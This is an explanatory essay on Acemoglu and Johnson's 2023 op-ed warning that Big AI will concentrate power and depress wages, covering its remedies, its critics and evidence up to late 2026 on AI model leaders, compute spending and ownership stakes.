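# Acemoglu and Johnson's 2023 op-ed "Big Tech Is Bad. Big A.I. Will Be Worse."

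## What did the op-ed claim, and how can its claims be tested?

*Big Tech Is Bad. Big A.I. Will Be Worse.* is an opinion article by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The New York Times published it on 9 June 2023, according to the Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work (2023), the MIT research centre to which both belong. Acemoglu and Johnson warned that Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were steering generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request) towards replacing workers. They also warned that the forces that once made industrialists share their gains had grown too weak to stop the two companies.

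Acemoglu and Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson of the University of Chicago for "studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024*, 2024). That work dealt largely with colonial institutions, not AI, but the op-ed is also about who holds power and what restrains them. Their book *Power and Progress* came out in the week of 17 May 2023 (MIT News, *An AI challenge only humans can solve*, 2023), about three weeks before the op-ed and six months after ChatGPT's release.

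Other newspapers reprinted the article, sometimes with cuts. The Khaleej Times of Dubai ran Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), *Big Tech is bad. Big AI will be worse*, on 14 June. That version includes a proposal near the end for a new corporate tax, one of the article's four remedies. The Indian paper DT Next left the proposal out.

### The argument

Before turning to jobs, Acemoglu and Johnson argued that control over information decides who has power. Their examples include ancient Mesopotamia, where most scribes were sons of elite families; the literate clergy and nobility of medieval Europe; and the people who decided what newspapers printed and radio stations broadcast. They also argued that access to outside facts weakened Soviet control over Eastern Europe. The early internet made opinions easier to express, until a few companies such as Facebook came to own the channels. Acemoglu and Johnson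 expected AI to make this worse because people were starting to accept a single answer from a chatbot instead of comparing several sources.

Acemoglu and Johnson wrote that Microsoft had made ChatGPT a household name in a few months and planned to invest $10 billion in it. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had just presented AI tools for email, spreadsheets and drafting text. Meta had given away its AI code, which might help it catch up, but they wrote that "all competitors to Alphabet and Microsoft remain far behind".

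Both leaders, on this account, shared a philosophy that Acemoglu and Johnson called machine intelligence: the aim of building computers that outperform people at particular activities. Their example was DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory known for programs that beat human experts at chess and Go. To this they added the doctrine that a company exists to maximise short-term shareholder wealth. In Acemoglu and Johnson's own summary of *Power and Progress*, they dated that doctrine's rise to the years after 1980, when influential people persuaded managers that putting shareholders first meant squeezing workers. Put the two ideas together and replacing people looks like the most productive use of AI. The op-ed's one example from working life is the supermarket self-checkout, which does little for the productivity of the remaining staff and annoys customers, but lets the owner fire clerks and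 strengthens management's hand. (Why a labour-saving machine might fail to raise wages is an economic argument in its own right, and the op-ed only gestures at it.)

Acemoglu and Johnson then turned to Karl Marx, who expected capitalism to end in monopoly ownership of the means of production, with oligarchs using their money to run the political system and keep workers poor. They held that Marx was wrong about the nineteenth century, for reasons that had little to do with the machines themselves: new industries and firms upset the old economic order, workers formed trade unions and won political representation, and governments learned to regulate. They called such forces countervailing power, a term that covers whatever limits what large firms can do, including unions, new competitors, elected governments and regulators.

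The op-ed compresses this history so much that someone who read nothing else could think conditions improved quickly. Acemoglu's *Written Testimony* (2023), given to a US Senate committee that November, described the first hundred years of the Industrial Revolution as "simply awful for the working classes", with stagnant real incomes and longer hours. Conditions began to improve after 1850. Britain extended the vote in stages between 1867 and 1928, legalised unions and abolished the "master and servant" laws that had made it hard for workers to quit. So Marx was wrong in the long run, but for decades the evidence seemed to support him.

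Finally, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the correction might not happen again. Generative AI takes more money than textile factories or steel mills did, so most of its obvious opportunities had already gone to Microsoft, then worth $2.4 trillion, and Alphabet, worth $1.6 trillion. Forty years of deregulation had weakened the unions and left the US government unable to regulate "anything larger than a kitten". Most members of Congress preferred to look away because of polarisation, fear of losing donors or worry about national security.

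### Four remedies

Acemoglu and Johnson's first remedy is for Congress to give individuals ownership of the data that companies use to build AI systems. They wanted this partly to give people leverage. If the companies need people's data, people can ask for something in return, including technology that raises workers' productivity.

Acemoglu and Johnson wanted machine usefulness, their name for the rival aim of building computers that extend what people can do. Two months later, in *Reframing AI* (2023), published by IFOW, a British institute that studies work, Acemoglu gave the example of a calculator, which is not intelligent but saves time and lets its user attempt harder problems. The op-ed attaches no law or budget to this aim. MIT Sloan's *What is machine usefulness?*, a short glossary entry based on the op-ed, lists the other three remedies as steps towards it, which seems the right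 reading. Machine usefulness is a broader idea than "pro-worker AI", the term they adopted later. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) reserve that label for technology that makes human skill and expertise more valuable. A tool that lets a novice do an expert's job is useful to the novice but may make the expertise less valuable.

Third, they asked for regulation to protect privacy and limit surveillance, including employers' use of AI to check in real time whether staff are behaving acceptably.

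The fourth remedy is a corporate tax whose rate rises with a company's profit in dollars. The op-ed gives no rates, but suppose, for illustration, that the first $10 billion of profit is taxed at 20% and everything above it at 40%. A company earning $60 billion would owe $22 billion, an effective rate of about 37%. If it split into six companies earning $10 billion each, they would owe a total of $12 billion, or 20%. Shareholders would gain $10 billion a year from the break-up and might push for it without a court order. If the company stayed whole, the extra revenue could pay for education and other public goods. The tax would target market power imprecisely because it depends on a company's size. The top rate would apply to a vast retailer with thin margins but not to a small firm with a monopoly in some niche.

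These four proposals are easy to confuse with what the authors proposed elsewhere. The book's list, as MIT News summarised it, shares data ownership with the op-ed but also includes a tax on digital advertising, public support for a wider range of research, and repeal of Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The book also proposes a different tax reform, meant to reward employment over automation. In the Senate testimony, Acemoglu put the tax burden at 25–30% on labour and about 5% on equipment and computers. Antitrust enforcement is absent from the op-ed, though many readers would expect it from the title. It appears at the end of the testimony and among the nine policy directions of Acemoglu and colleagues in 2026. The appeal to elected government has been constant. In October 2026, Acemoglu wrote of AI that "Its direction is for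 democratic institutions to decide", in posts collected by Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

### Descriptions, warnings and proposals

Some of the op-ed's claims are about June 2023 and can be checked against evidence from that month. The most important of these is that every competitor was far behind, which was doubtful at the time.

Chatbot Arena, a public website, showed visitors two anonymous chatbot answers side by side and asked which was better. Its operators turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. LMSYS Org's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) used 27,000 votes collected by late May. In LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)*, which covers votes up to 19 June, OpenAI's GPT-4 led with 1227 points, followed by Claude-v1, from the start-up Anthropic, with 1178. Google's PaLM chat model had 1038, slightly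 below Guanaco-33B and Vicuna-13B, two free models that academic researchers had built on a model released by Meta. By the standard Elo formula, Claude's 140-point lead over Google's model means it would win about 69% of decided contests between them.

Those votes measured only the quality of chat answers. Acemoglu and Johnson cited market value, and the two giants were far ahead of a start-up in money, data and reach. But if "far behind" refers to the ability to build a leading model, the ranking contradicts the claim.

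The op-ed never mentions OpenAI, which made ChatGPT with Microsoft's financial backing. It presents ChatGPT as Microsoft's product, much as the authors' book summary attributes it to "an alliance led by Microsoft". By 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues were writing of "OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT". Omitting OpenAI made the two-company picture simpler than the reality, and anyone testing that picture has to choose whether to count the firms that build the models or the firms that fund them.

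The op-ed's warnings are conditional. The firmest is "Without intervention, this history will repeat itself." Softer ones are that AI "could even usher in" what Marx foresaw and that there is "a real danger" of manipulation. Acemoglu and Johnson never said how much intervention would be enough, which makes the central warning hard to refute. If the feared outcome doesn't arrive, a defender can point to some law or lawsuit and say that there was intervention. Anyone testing the warning fairly has to establish whether anything like the four remedies came into force before looking at the outcomes.

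The op-ed gives no date or figure for what would happen, and all its dollar amounts describe 2023. It doesn't forecast wages either. Readers have to infer its pessimism about pay from the poor workers in the Marx passage and the fired clerks in the self-checkout example. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) came closer to a forecast in December, six months after the op-ed, in *Rebalancing AI*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. They expected AI to raise output less than enthusiasts claimed, and made the testable statement that on the current path "the first-order impact is likely to be increased inequality within industrial countries".

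Acemoglu and Johnson were also less sure about monopoly outside the op-ed. In the book summary, they wrote that "perhaps" only two or a few powerful companies would remain. In the testimony, Acemoglu described two possible futures, one with open-source models and many small providers and the other with a few dominant firms, and cited the op-ed when discussing the second. For the op-ed's proposals, which can't be true or false, one can check whether a legislature adopted them and, if it did, whether they worked.

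### What to measure

We can test the warning about concentration by looking at who builds the leading models, who owns or finances the builders, and who collects the profits. The industry may be concentrated by one of these measures but not by another. For example, a dozen laboratories might compete on quality while renting their computers from the same two or three companies.

The claim behind the self-checkout example can be tested on exposed jobs, meaning those whose tasks AI can do. If Acemoglu and Johnson were right, employment or pay in these jobs should fall relative to similar jobs with little exposure, and productivity should not rise much. The test has to include productivity because a large gain can create work elsewhere, and the self-checkout complaint is about machines that bring no such gain. A fall in employment alone is weak evidence because interest rates and ordinary downturns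 also reduce employment.

Marx's prophecy, at the scale of a whole economy, calls for the labour share: the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose method is set out in *Estimating the US labor share*, divides the compensation that workers earn in a period by the output of the same period. Dividing both by hours worked gives

labour share = hourly compensation ÷ output per hour

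so the share falls whenever pay grows more slowly than productivity. Take a labour share of 58%. If output per hour rises by 3% and hourly pay by 1%, both in the same prices, the share drops to about 56.9% although workers earn more than before. A falling labour share therefore shows capital gaining ground. It does not show that workers are getting poorer, which is what Marx predicted.

The measure has other problems. One version counts only employees, while another adds an estimate for the self-employed, assuming they earn the same hourly pay as employees. The two versions give different levels, so their figures cannot be compared directly. The share also moves with the business cycle, typically falling by about 1.3 percentage points in the three quarters after a recession ends. It was also falling long before generative AI. In the US nonfarm business sector, it went below 60% for the first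 time in 2005 and reached 56.0% at the end of 2011, before recovering to 58.4% by late 2016. Economists have attributed the decline to cheaper computers, offshoring and the way the statistics treat the self-employed. A further decline after 2023 would therefore be consistent with the op-ed but would not prove that AI caused it.

The labour share also does not measure inequality among workers, because a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wage both count as labour income. Measuring that inequality requires data on wage gaps, for instance between people with and without university degrees. US wage inequality has also been rising for decades. In his testimony, Acemoglu drew on his own research to attribute more than half of the rise since 1980, and perhaps three quarters, to automation. Generative AI may make the gap between graduates and other workers harder to interpret, because it can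 do some of the work of well-paid graduates. If their pay fell towards everyone else's, the gap would narrow even though workers as a group were worse off.

None of these figures tests the article's most serious claim, that control of information by a few ends in "political and economic oppression", and no statistical agency publishes a series that does. The claim can be tested only indirectly, by checking whether people still get their facts from several independent sources and whether governments can make an AI company act against its wishes.

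## Why would AI run by a few firms fail to raise wages, and is the argument sound?

The fired supermarket clerks in the op-ed illustrate an argument that Acemoglu and Johnson made at length in *Power and Progress*. They argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that higher productivity brings higher wages by itself. For example, *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, forecasts that AI will make workers more productive and that "higher wages will eventually follow".

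### Average and marginal productivity

In the standard theory, which Acemoglu and Johnson accept, hiring and pay depend on marginal productivity, the output that one more worker would add. An employer deciding whether to hire that worker compares the value of the added output with the wage. Statistical agencies usually publish average productivity instead, which is total output divided by the number of workers.

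The two often move together, but nothing guarantees it, as Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) explain in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. They do so under the Cobb-Douglas formula, a textbook description of an economy in which output is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. An extra worker then adds

marginal product = (1 − α) × (Y ÷ L)

which is a fixed fraction of the average. Automation can break the link by shrinking the fraction, because machines now do tasks that people used to do. Suppose labour's fraction drops from 0.6 to 0.5 while output per worker rises by 10%, from 100 to 110. The marginal product falls from 60 to 55. Output per worker would have to rise by 20% just to keep it at 60.

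In a hypothetical shop, ten clerks, each earning $20 an hour, serve 100 customers an hour. The owner installs kiosks that cost $114 an hour and dismisses six clerks. The other four still serve 100 customers an hour, so output per clerk rises from 10 customers an hour to 25. But the combined cost of clerks and kiosks is $194 an hour, only $6 less than before, while the clerks' total pay falls from $200 to $80. Acemoglu and Johnson call this "so-so automation," which displaces workers but only slightly cuts costs or improves output.

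If the kiosks instead cost $30 an hour, six clerks still lose their jobs and output per clerk is still 25, but total cost drops to $110. If the shop passes the $90 saving on to its customers, they can spend it on other things, and the firms that make them may need more staff. The shop may also attract more customers now that serving each one costs $1.10 instead of $2. At 250 customers an hour, it would need ten clerks again.

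So-so automation can hurt workers even in an industry with hundreds of competitors, but the number of firms running the technology affects who gets the savings. Competition forces a shop to pass on much of its saving, which it could keep if it had no rivals. A dominant supplier can also keep the gains. A kiosk company, for example, might charge $114 an hour for machines that cost it $30 an hour to provide. The shop's accounts would then look exactly as they did in the first version, and the $84 difference would be the supplier's profit. Its shareholders would spend some of that money, but customers would get hardly any of it.

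### New tasks and bargaining power

Labour's share of income in the United States rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century. If automation were the only force affecting that share, two centuries of it should have pushed the share towards zero. Acemoglu and colleagues mainly credit new tasks, meaning work that people could not have done before some invention created the need for it. New tasks raise both output and labour's share of it. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 were in occupational specialities that did not exist in 1940.

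New jobs do not necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation in the United States mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required far more schooling.

Bargaining power is the last part of the mechanism. Even when an extra worker becomes more valuable to a firm, the firm may not raise wages if its staff can't negotiate or leave. Bargaining power also affects which machines a firm buys. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that managers target automation at jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere, because automating those jobs lets the firm recover the most extra pay. A firm might even choose a machine that lowers its total output if the owners' share rises enough to increase their profit.

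### Britain's handloom weavers

In Acemoglu and Johnson's main historical case, workers first did well and then fared terribly. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut that to 300 hours. All the cheap yarn had to be woven, so weaving by hand at home boomed. By some accounts, weavers between 1780 and 1800 worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings.

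After the power loom arrived, handloom weavers' pay more than halved in 14 years, adjusted for inflation. In 1806, a weaver earned about 240 pence (20 shillings) a week, twice the pay of a cotton factory worker. By 1820, the weaver earned 99 pence and the factory worker 124. (MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) gives the 1820 gap as 25%, but it is 20% by these figures.)

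Few weavers could find better work. Machines already did much of the spinning, the cotton factories were growing too slowly to employ many weavers, and some weavers would not give up their independence for factory discipline. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. The historian E.P. Thompson put this loss of power at the centre of his account. In 1819, the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying that his opinion had changed considerably.

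Power looms explain why handloom weavers' pay kept falling, to 75 pence by 1830, better than they explain why it began to fall. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton were falling from 1800, but almost all of Britain's cotton weaving was done by hand until at least 1806. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when there were still some 240,000 handloom weavers, 30% more than in 1806. Power looms were also hardly faster than handlooms in the first decade of the century, and only by the mid-1820s were they up to seven and a half times as fast. Overcrowding probably explains part of the early fall in pay, since the trade was easy to learn and cheap to enter.

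Acemoglu and Johnson compare estimates of how much real wages rose across the British economy between 1770 and 1833, which range from 8% to 40% depending on the wage and price series. Even 40% is modest for 63 years. Wages did "eventually follow" productivity, but too late for someone who took up weaving in 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson also quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who note that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up.

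### The critics of the book

Most of the detailed criticism of this argument addresses the book, not the op-ed. In the same week as the op-ed, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He rejected the Marxist fear that owners will take everything, arguing that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible. That is a fair answer to the worry that only a few people will get to use AI, but it doesn't help much with wages, since a clerk who can use a chatbot can still lose their job to a kiosk.

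In *Book review*, published nine months after the book, the economics blogger Noah Smith pointed out that other countries had industrialised with descendants of the same textile machines. For a time, China made most of the world's clothes, and its garment workers' wages rose sharply. Bangladesh also specialises in garments, and its incomes have tripled since 1990.

This is consistent with Acemoglu and Johnson's theory, because Chinese and Bangladeshi factories sold to the whole world, and many of their workers came from farms, not from a skilled trade that the machines had just destroyed. But if the same loom can raise or lower wages depending on export markets, other jobs and bargaining power, then the weavers' history shows that automation can impoverish people but doesn't establish that AI will.

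Smith also had a simpler explanation for flat wages in early industrial Britain, which is that productivity hardly grew. He quoted the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's estimates that output per worker rose by about 16% and real wages by about 12% between 1770 and 1820. On those figures, workers got most of a small gain. Cotton is harder to explain this way because its productivity shot up while pay collapsed, but it was at most 8% of the economy then. As Smith noticed, the book also says that so-so automation produces slow productivity growth. Both explanations therefore predict slow growth in productivity and wages, so wage data alone can't distinguish between them.

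The economist Joshua Gans admired the book's treatment of power but thought it was wrong about AI. The book predicts so-so results from AI because people are already good at most of what they do, so replacing them gains little. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans countered that coding assistants had already raised programmers' productivity by as much as 50%. He added that reorganising a business around AI is so much trouble that firms will do it only for a large gain.

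Events have favoured Gans on this point. In July 2026, Acemoglu conceded to the economist Tyler Cowen that AI models had advanced faster than he had expected, though he found their practical applications sluggish (Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*). In the imaginary shop, this means the kiosks are getting cheaper. Six clerks still lose their jobs, but more money is left over to create work elsewhere, so it matters more who gets that money.

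Other critics doubted that anyone can steer technology. Acemoglu and Johnson write as if firms can choose between machines that replace people and machines that give them new things to do. Smith found no case in their book of a union or government pushing a firm from one to the other. Barthold (2023) made a similar complaint in *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, a review for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The book praises Airbnb and condemns Kronos, a program for scheduling staff, but Barthold saw no explanation of how developers could have produced one without the other.

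Acemoglu told Cowen that when Japanese, South Korean and, to some extent, German carmakers brought in robots, they redesigned jobs to create new tasks, while American firms did not. This is evidence that firms can choose how to use automation, but not that anyone outside them can influence the choice. Smith had already objected that Japanese manufacturing wages had been falling since the early 1990s, so workers there may not have gained much from the new tasks. Acemoglu also told Cowen that he had never wanted a regulator to approve only worker-friendly AI. He would start by changing the ambitions of technology entrepreneurs and give public policy a supporting role. His approach therefore doesn't need the central planner that Barthold feared, but it leaves open why entrepreneurs would change their ambitions.

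Daniel Sarewitz criticised Acemoglu and Johnson's book *Power and Progress* from the left in "Economists Being Economists" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2024). He reads the book's own history as showing that firms adopt worker-friendly technology when scarce labour and organised workers leave them no alternative, so "choice" explains very little. This objection is weaker against the op-ed, because the op-ed's account of the nineteenth century already gives the credit to unions, votes and regulation.

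### What would count as pro-worker AI?

In their 2026 paper on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five types of technology and illustrate them mostly with tools for electricians. All five raise output per hour.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
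| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cables | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for established experts | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre optics | Up | Up | Yes |

A better tool may not raise an electrician's pay, because faster work can lower the price of the job. An oximeter lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen, which once required a blood sample, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse.

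Their longer example is aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools. The first guides an untrained person through each repair. Airlines would no longer need to pay for certified expertise, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The second advises trained mechanics on tests, procedures and paperwork. It lets them tackle harder faults, but it also lets beginners compete for work that once went to veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost nobody in it yet.

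Only the spacecraft tool is unambiguously pro-worker, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such tools may be rare. They also admit that today's trainees will eventually become established workers, who may not welcome a better version that trains their competitors faster. So the one clear case depends on a shortage of experts, which the tool would end if it succeeded.

Gans thought the definition of a pro-worker tool contained a paradox. Such a tool is supposed to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise commands high pay because it is scarce. By that reasoning, universal schooling is suspect because it ended the advantage of the few who could read, yet Gans wrote that nobody calls education bad for workers.

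Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in their 2026 paper by saying that a technology can fail their test and still be desirable. They withhold the label from ride-hailing apps, for example, but acknowledge that the apps helped passengers and opened driving jobs to millions. The label therefore picks out technologies that leave no workers worse off. This is coherent but a poor guide to policy, because a government that applied the same standard elsewhere would have to hesitate over supporting schools too.

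Gans also asked what market failure the policies were meant to fix. With fossil fuels, it was the unpriced cost of pollution. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several failures in AI: managers who automate to weaken their staff's bargaining position, developers whose business is already selling automation, and a research culture fixated on machines that surpass people at everything. The first is the most convincing because a firm can profit by choosing a less productive machine that weakens its staff's position, while making the economy poorer. But Acemoglu and colleagues have no authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into automation, only what they call "anecdotal evidence" that it is a great deal.

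### Does a shortage of workers change the answer?

In July 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues published a much more positive finding about labour-saving machines in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*. They compared birth rates in 1950 with economic growth between 1970 and 2020. One fewer birth per 100 people was associated with about 27% higher output per working-age adult across countries, and roughly 8% higher wages across local labour markets in the United States. They argue that firms short of young workers adopted labour-saving technology. According to the MIT Stone Center, this raised both average earnings and productivity.

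Smith criticized this in August. In the new paper, automation raises wages. In earlier work, Acemoglu had found that industrial robots reduced them, and he had warned that AI on its current path would push wages down without raising productivity much. Smith objected that Acemoglu couldn't tell people both to relax about ageing because automation will compensate for it and to worry about automation because it lowers wages.

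Smith doubted the statistics too. He noted that the result for countries loses statistical significance after the paper adjusts for factors such as initial education and urbanisation. He found the American wage result stronger but suspected it had another cause, the movement of talented people and high-value industries to cities such as Boston and San Francisco, which would raise wages there regardless of past birth rates.

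Cowen had already asked Acemoglu about the apparent contradiction in the interview recorded on 15 July. Acemoglu answered that automation can raise or reduce real wages. He said it can be very important for growth when firms automate because workers are scarce, though societies still have to choose how to use it. Suppose the owner of the imaginary shop can find only four clerks. Kiosks let them serve 100 customers an hour instead of 40, and nobody loses a job.

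So the two positions are consistent, but the theory can't predict AI's effect on wages unless we know which workers are scarce. Acemoglu told Cowen that he expected shortages especially in manual tasks. An ageing country may therefore run short of workers mainly in jobs that a chatbot can't do.

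## Has control of AI concentrated in a few companies, and has anything checked them?

In 2023, Acemoglu and Johnson expected Microsoft and Alphabet to dominate AI. By December 2026 several more companies were building strong models, but the most successful newcomers relied on a small group of chip and cloud companies for computing power, money and customers.

### Who builds the leading models?

In December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Microsoft was not in the leading group. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that he told staff in October that the company had trained the model with a quarter of the computing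 power. But *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis that attributed about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

The leading companies also face competition from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. When the op-ed appeared, Meta was about to release Llama 2, which the research firm SemiAnalysis calls the first open model to approach the frontier. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

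The gap may be wider than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found across 17 benchmarks that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests probably measure the gap better.

Even a ten-month lag limits what a company can charge for last year's abilities. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today will cost less than 8 cents in a year. The speed depends heavily on the test, and earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

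On the newest abilities, however, open models remain "in a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models. It counted only four substantive providers of closed models. Many more companies publish open ones, but users concentrate on a few of them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automation. That would be good for competition but not necessarily for clerks, because a competitive industry can also automate their jobs.

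### Who has the computing power?

Building a leading model keeps getting more expensive, even as the cost of matching an old one falls. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. Annualized, that is about a ninetyfold increase. The op-ed's claim about the high cost of generative AI looks stronger now than in 2023, when academics could build a chatbot to rival Google's.

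Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had made about $895 billion in future spending commitments. An amended filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026)). Four quarters at that level would bring in $67.8 billion, less than the $70.7 billion due in those 12 months, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing.

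The headline total is a rough guide to what Anthropic will pay. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of the original figure. But the total leaves out $150–175 billion in computing payments that Anthropic expects to make.

Few companies can buy on this scale, though they include some outside the op-ed's focus. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, belongs to SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. So although China's open models may be only months behind, its computing power lags much further.

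Nvidia supplies most of these companies with chips, which gives it a strong position whichever model wins. The most important rival to its chips is Google's TPU. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped computing power equivalent to two million Nvidia H100 chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. This weakens Nvidia's hold on the market but strengthens Google's parent company, Alphabet, one of the two companies the op-ed warned about.

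### Who owns the model makers?

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, took Anthropic's figures from its final prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public. The OpenAI figures come from Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of one of Microsoft's quarterly filings. Microsoft announced the cloud contract in October 2025.

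| Investor | Model maker | Stake | Promised purchases of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% | A further $250 billion |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, without votes | At least $110 billion, 2026–2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, without votes | At least $121.3 billion, 2026–2033 |

Microsoft still owned about 27% of OpenAI on 31 March 2026, according to a post on bubbles.town. Amazon's share of Anthropic could rise to 23.6% if it converted all its loan notes into shares. Microsoft and Amazon also invest in each other's AI partners. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in it, and Microsoft joined a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares in November. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of those shares, and the other buyers were chip companies (Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic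 after IPO* (2026)). The buyers will presumably get much of the money back as payment for chips and computing.

These stakes give the investors profits but little formal control. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Amazon and Google therefore can't vote Anthropic's managers out. This addresses one fear about big technology companies, but a few founders and trustees still control a very large company.

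Amazon's and Google's contracts with Anthropic probably matter more than their shares in it. Anthropic must pay them minimum sums "regardless of actual usage". About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Those companies keep a fee on each sale and can see some of Anthropic's prices. They also compete with it for customers, except where they resell its models. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud partners might put their own need for computing first. Lina Khan opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust agencies. She said that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about. The agency published a staff report in January 2025, and the investments have grown since.

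Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. According to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), OpenAI brought in $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of the total and more than Xbox did. The companies' relationship has become less exclusive (24matins, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*, 2026), but Microsoft would lose a great deal if OpenAI failed or took its business elsewhere.

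The op-ed valued Microsoft at $2.4 trillion and Alphabet at $1.6 trillion. Microsoft first passed $4 trillion in July 2025, and Alphabet did in January 2026. Anthropic, a small start-up when the op-ed appeared, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That figure includes shares that holders of options and notes could still claim. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6% of those already issued, so at $83 each the issued shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, which is a fairer comparison with the op-ed's figures. Investors valued OpenAI at roughly $850 billion after a $122 billion funding round (Richmond (2026), in *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation*).

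New companies broke into the industry, and two of them became enormous. Acemoglu and Johnson counted new firms among the forces that proved Marx wrong. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google, between them, rent computing power to these two companies, sell their models and own large stakes in them, so the newcomers probably threaten them less than independent rivals would.

### Acemoglu's 30 percent

In the July 2026 interview for Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked why anyone should worry about AI centralising power when large American corporations were already using open models, often from China. Acemoglu answered, "I go back and forth on this." He put the probability at about 30% that competition and copying will prevent the makers of the underlying models from earning much, and that the profits will go instead to chip companies such as Nvidia or to companies that build applications. He added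 that he was "just making it up", since nobody could have an objective probability.

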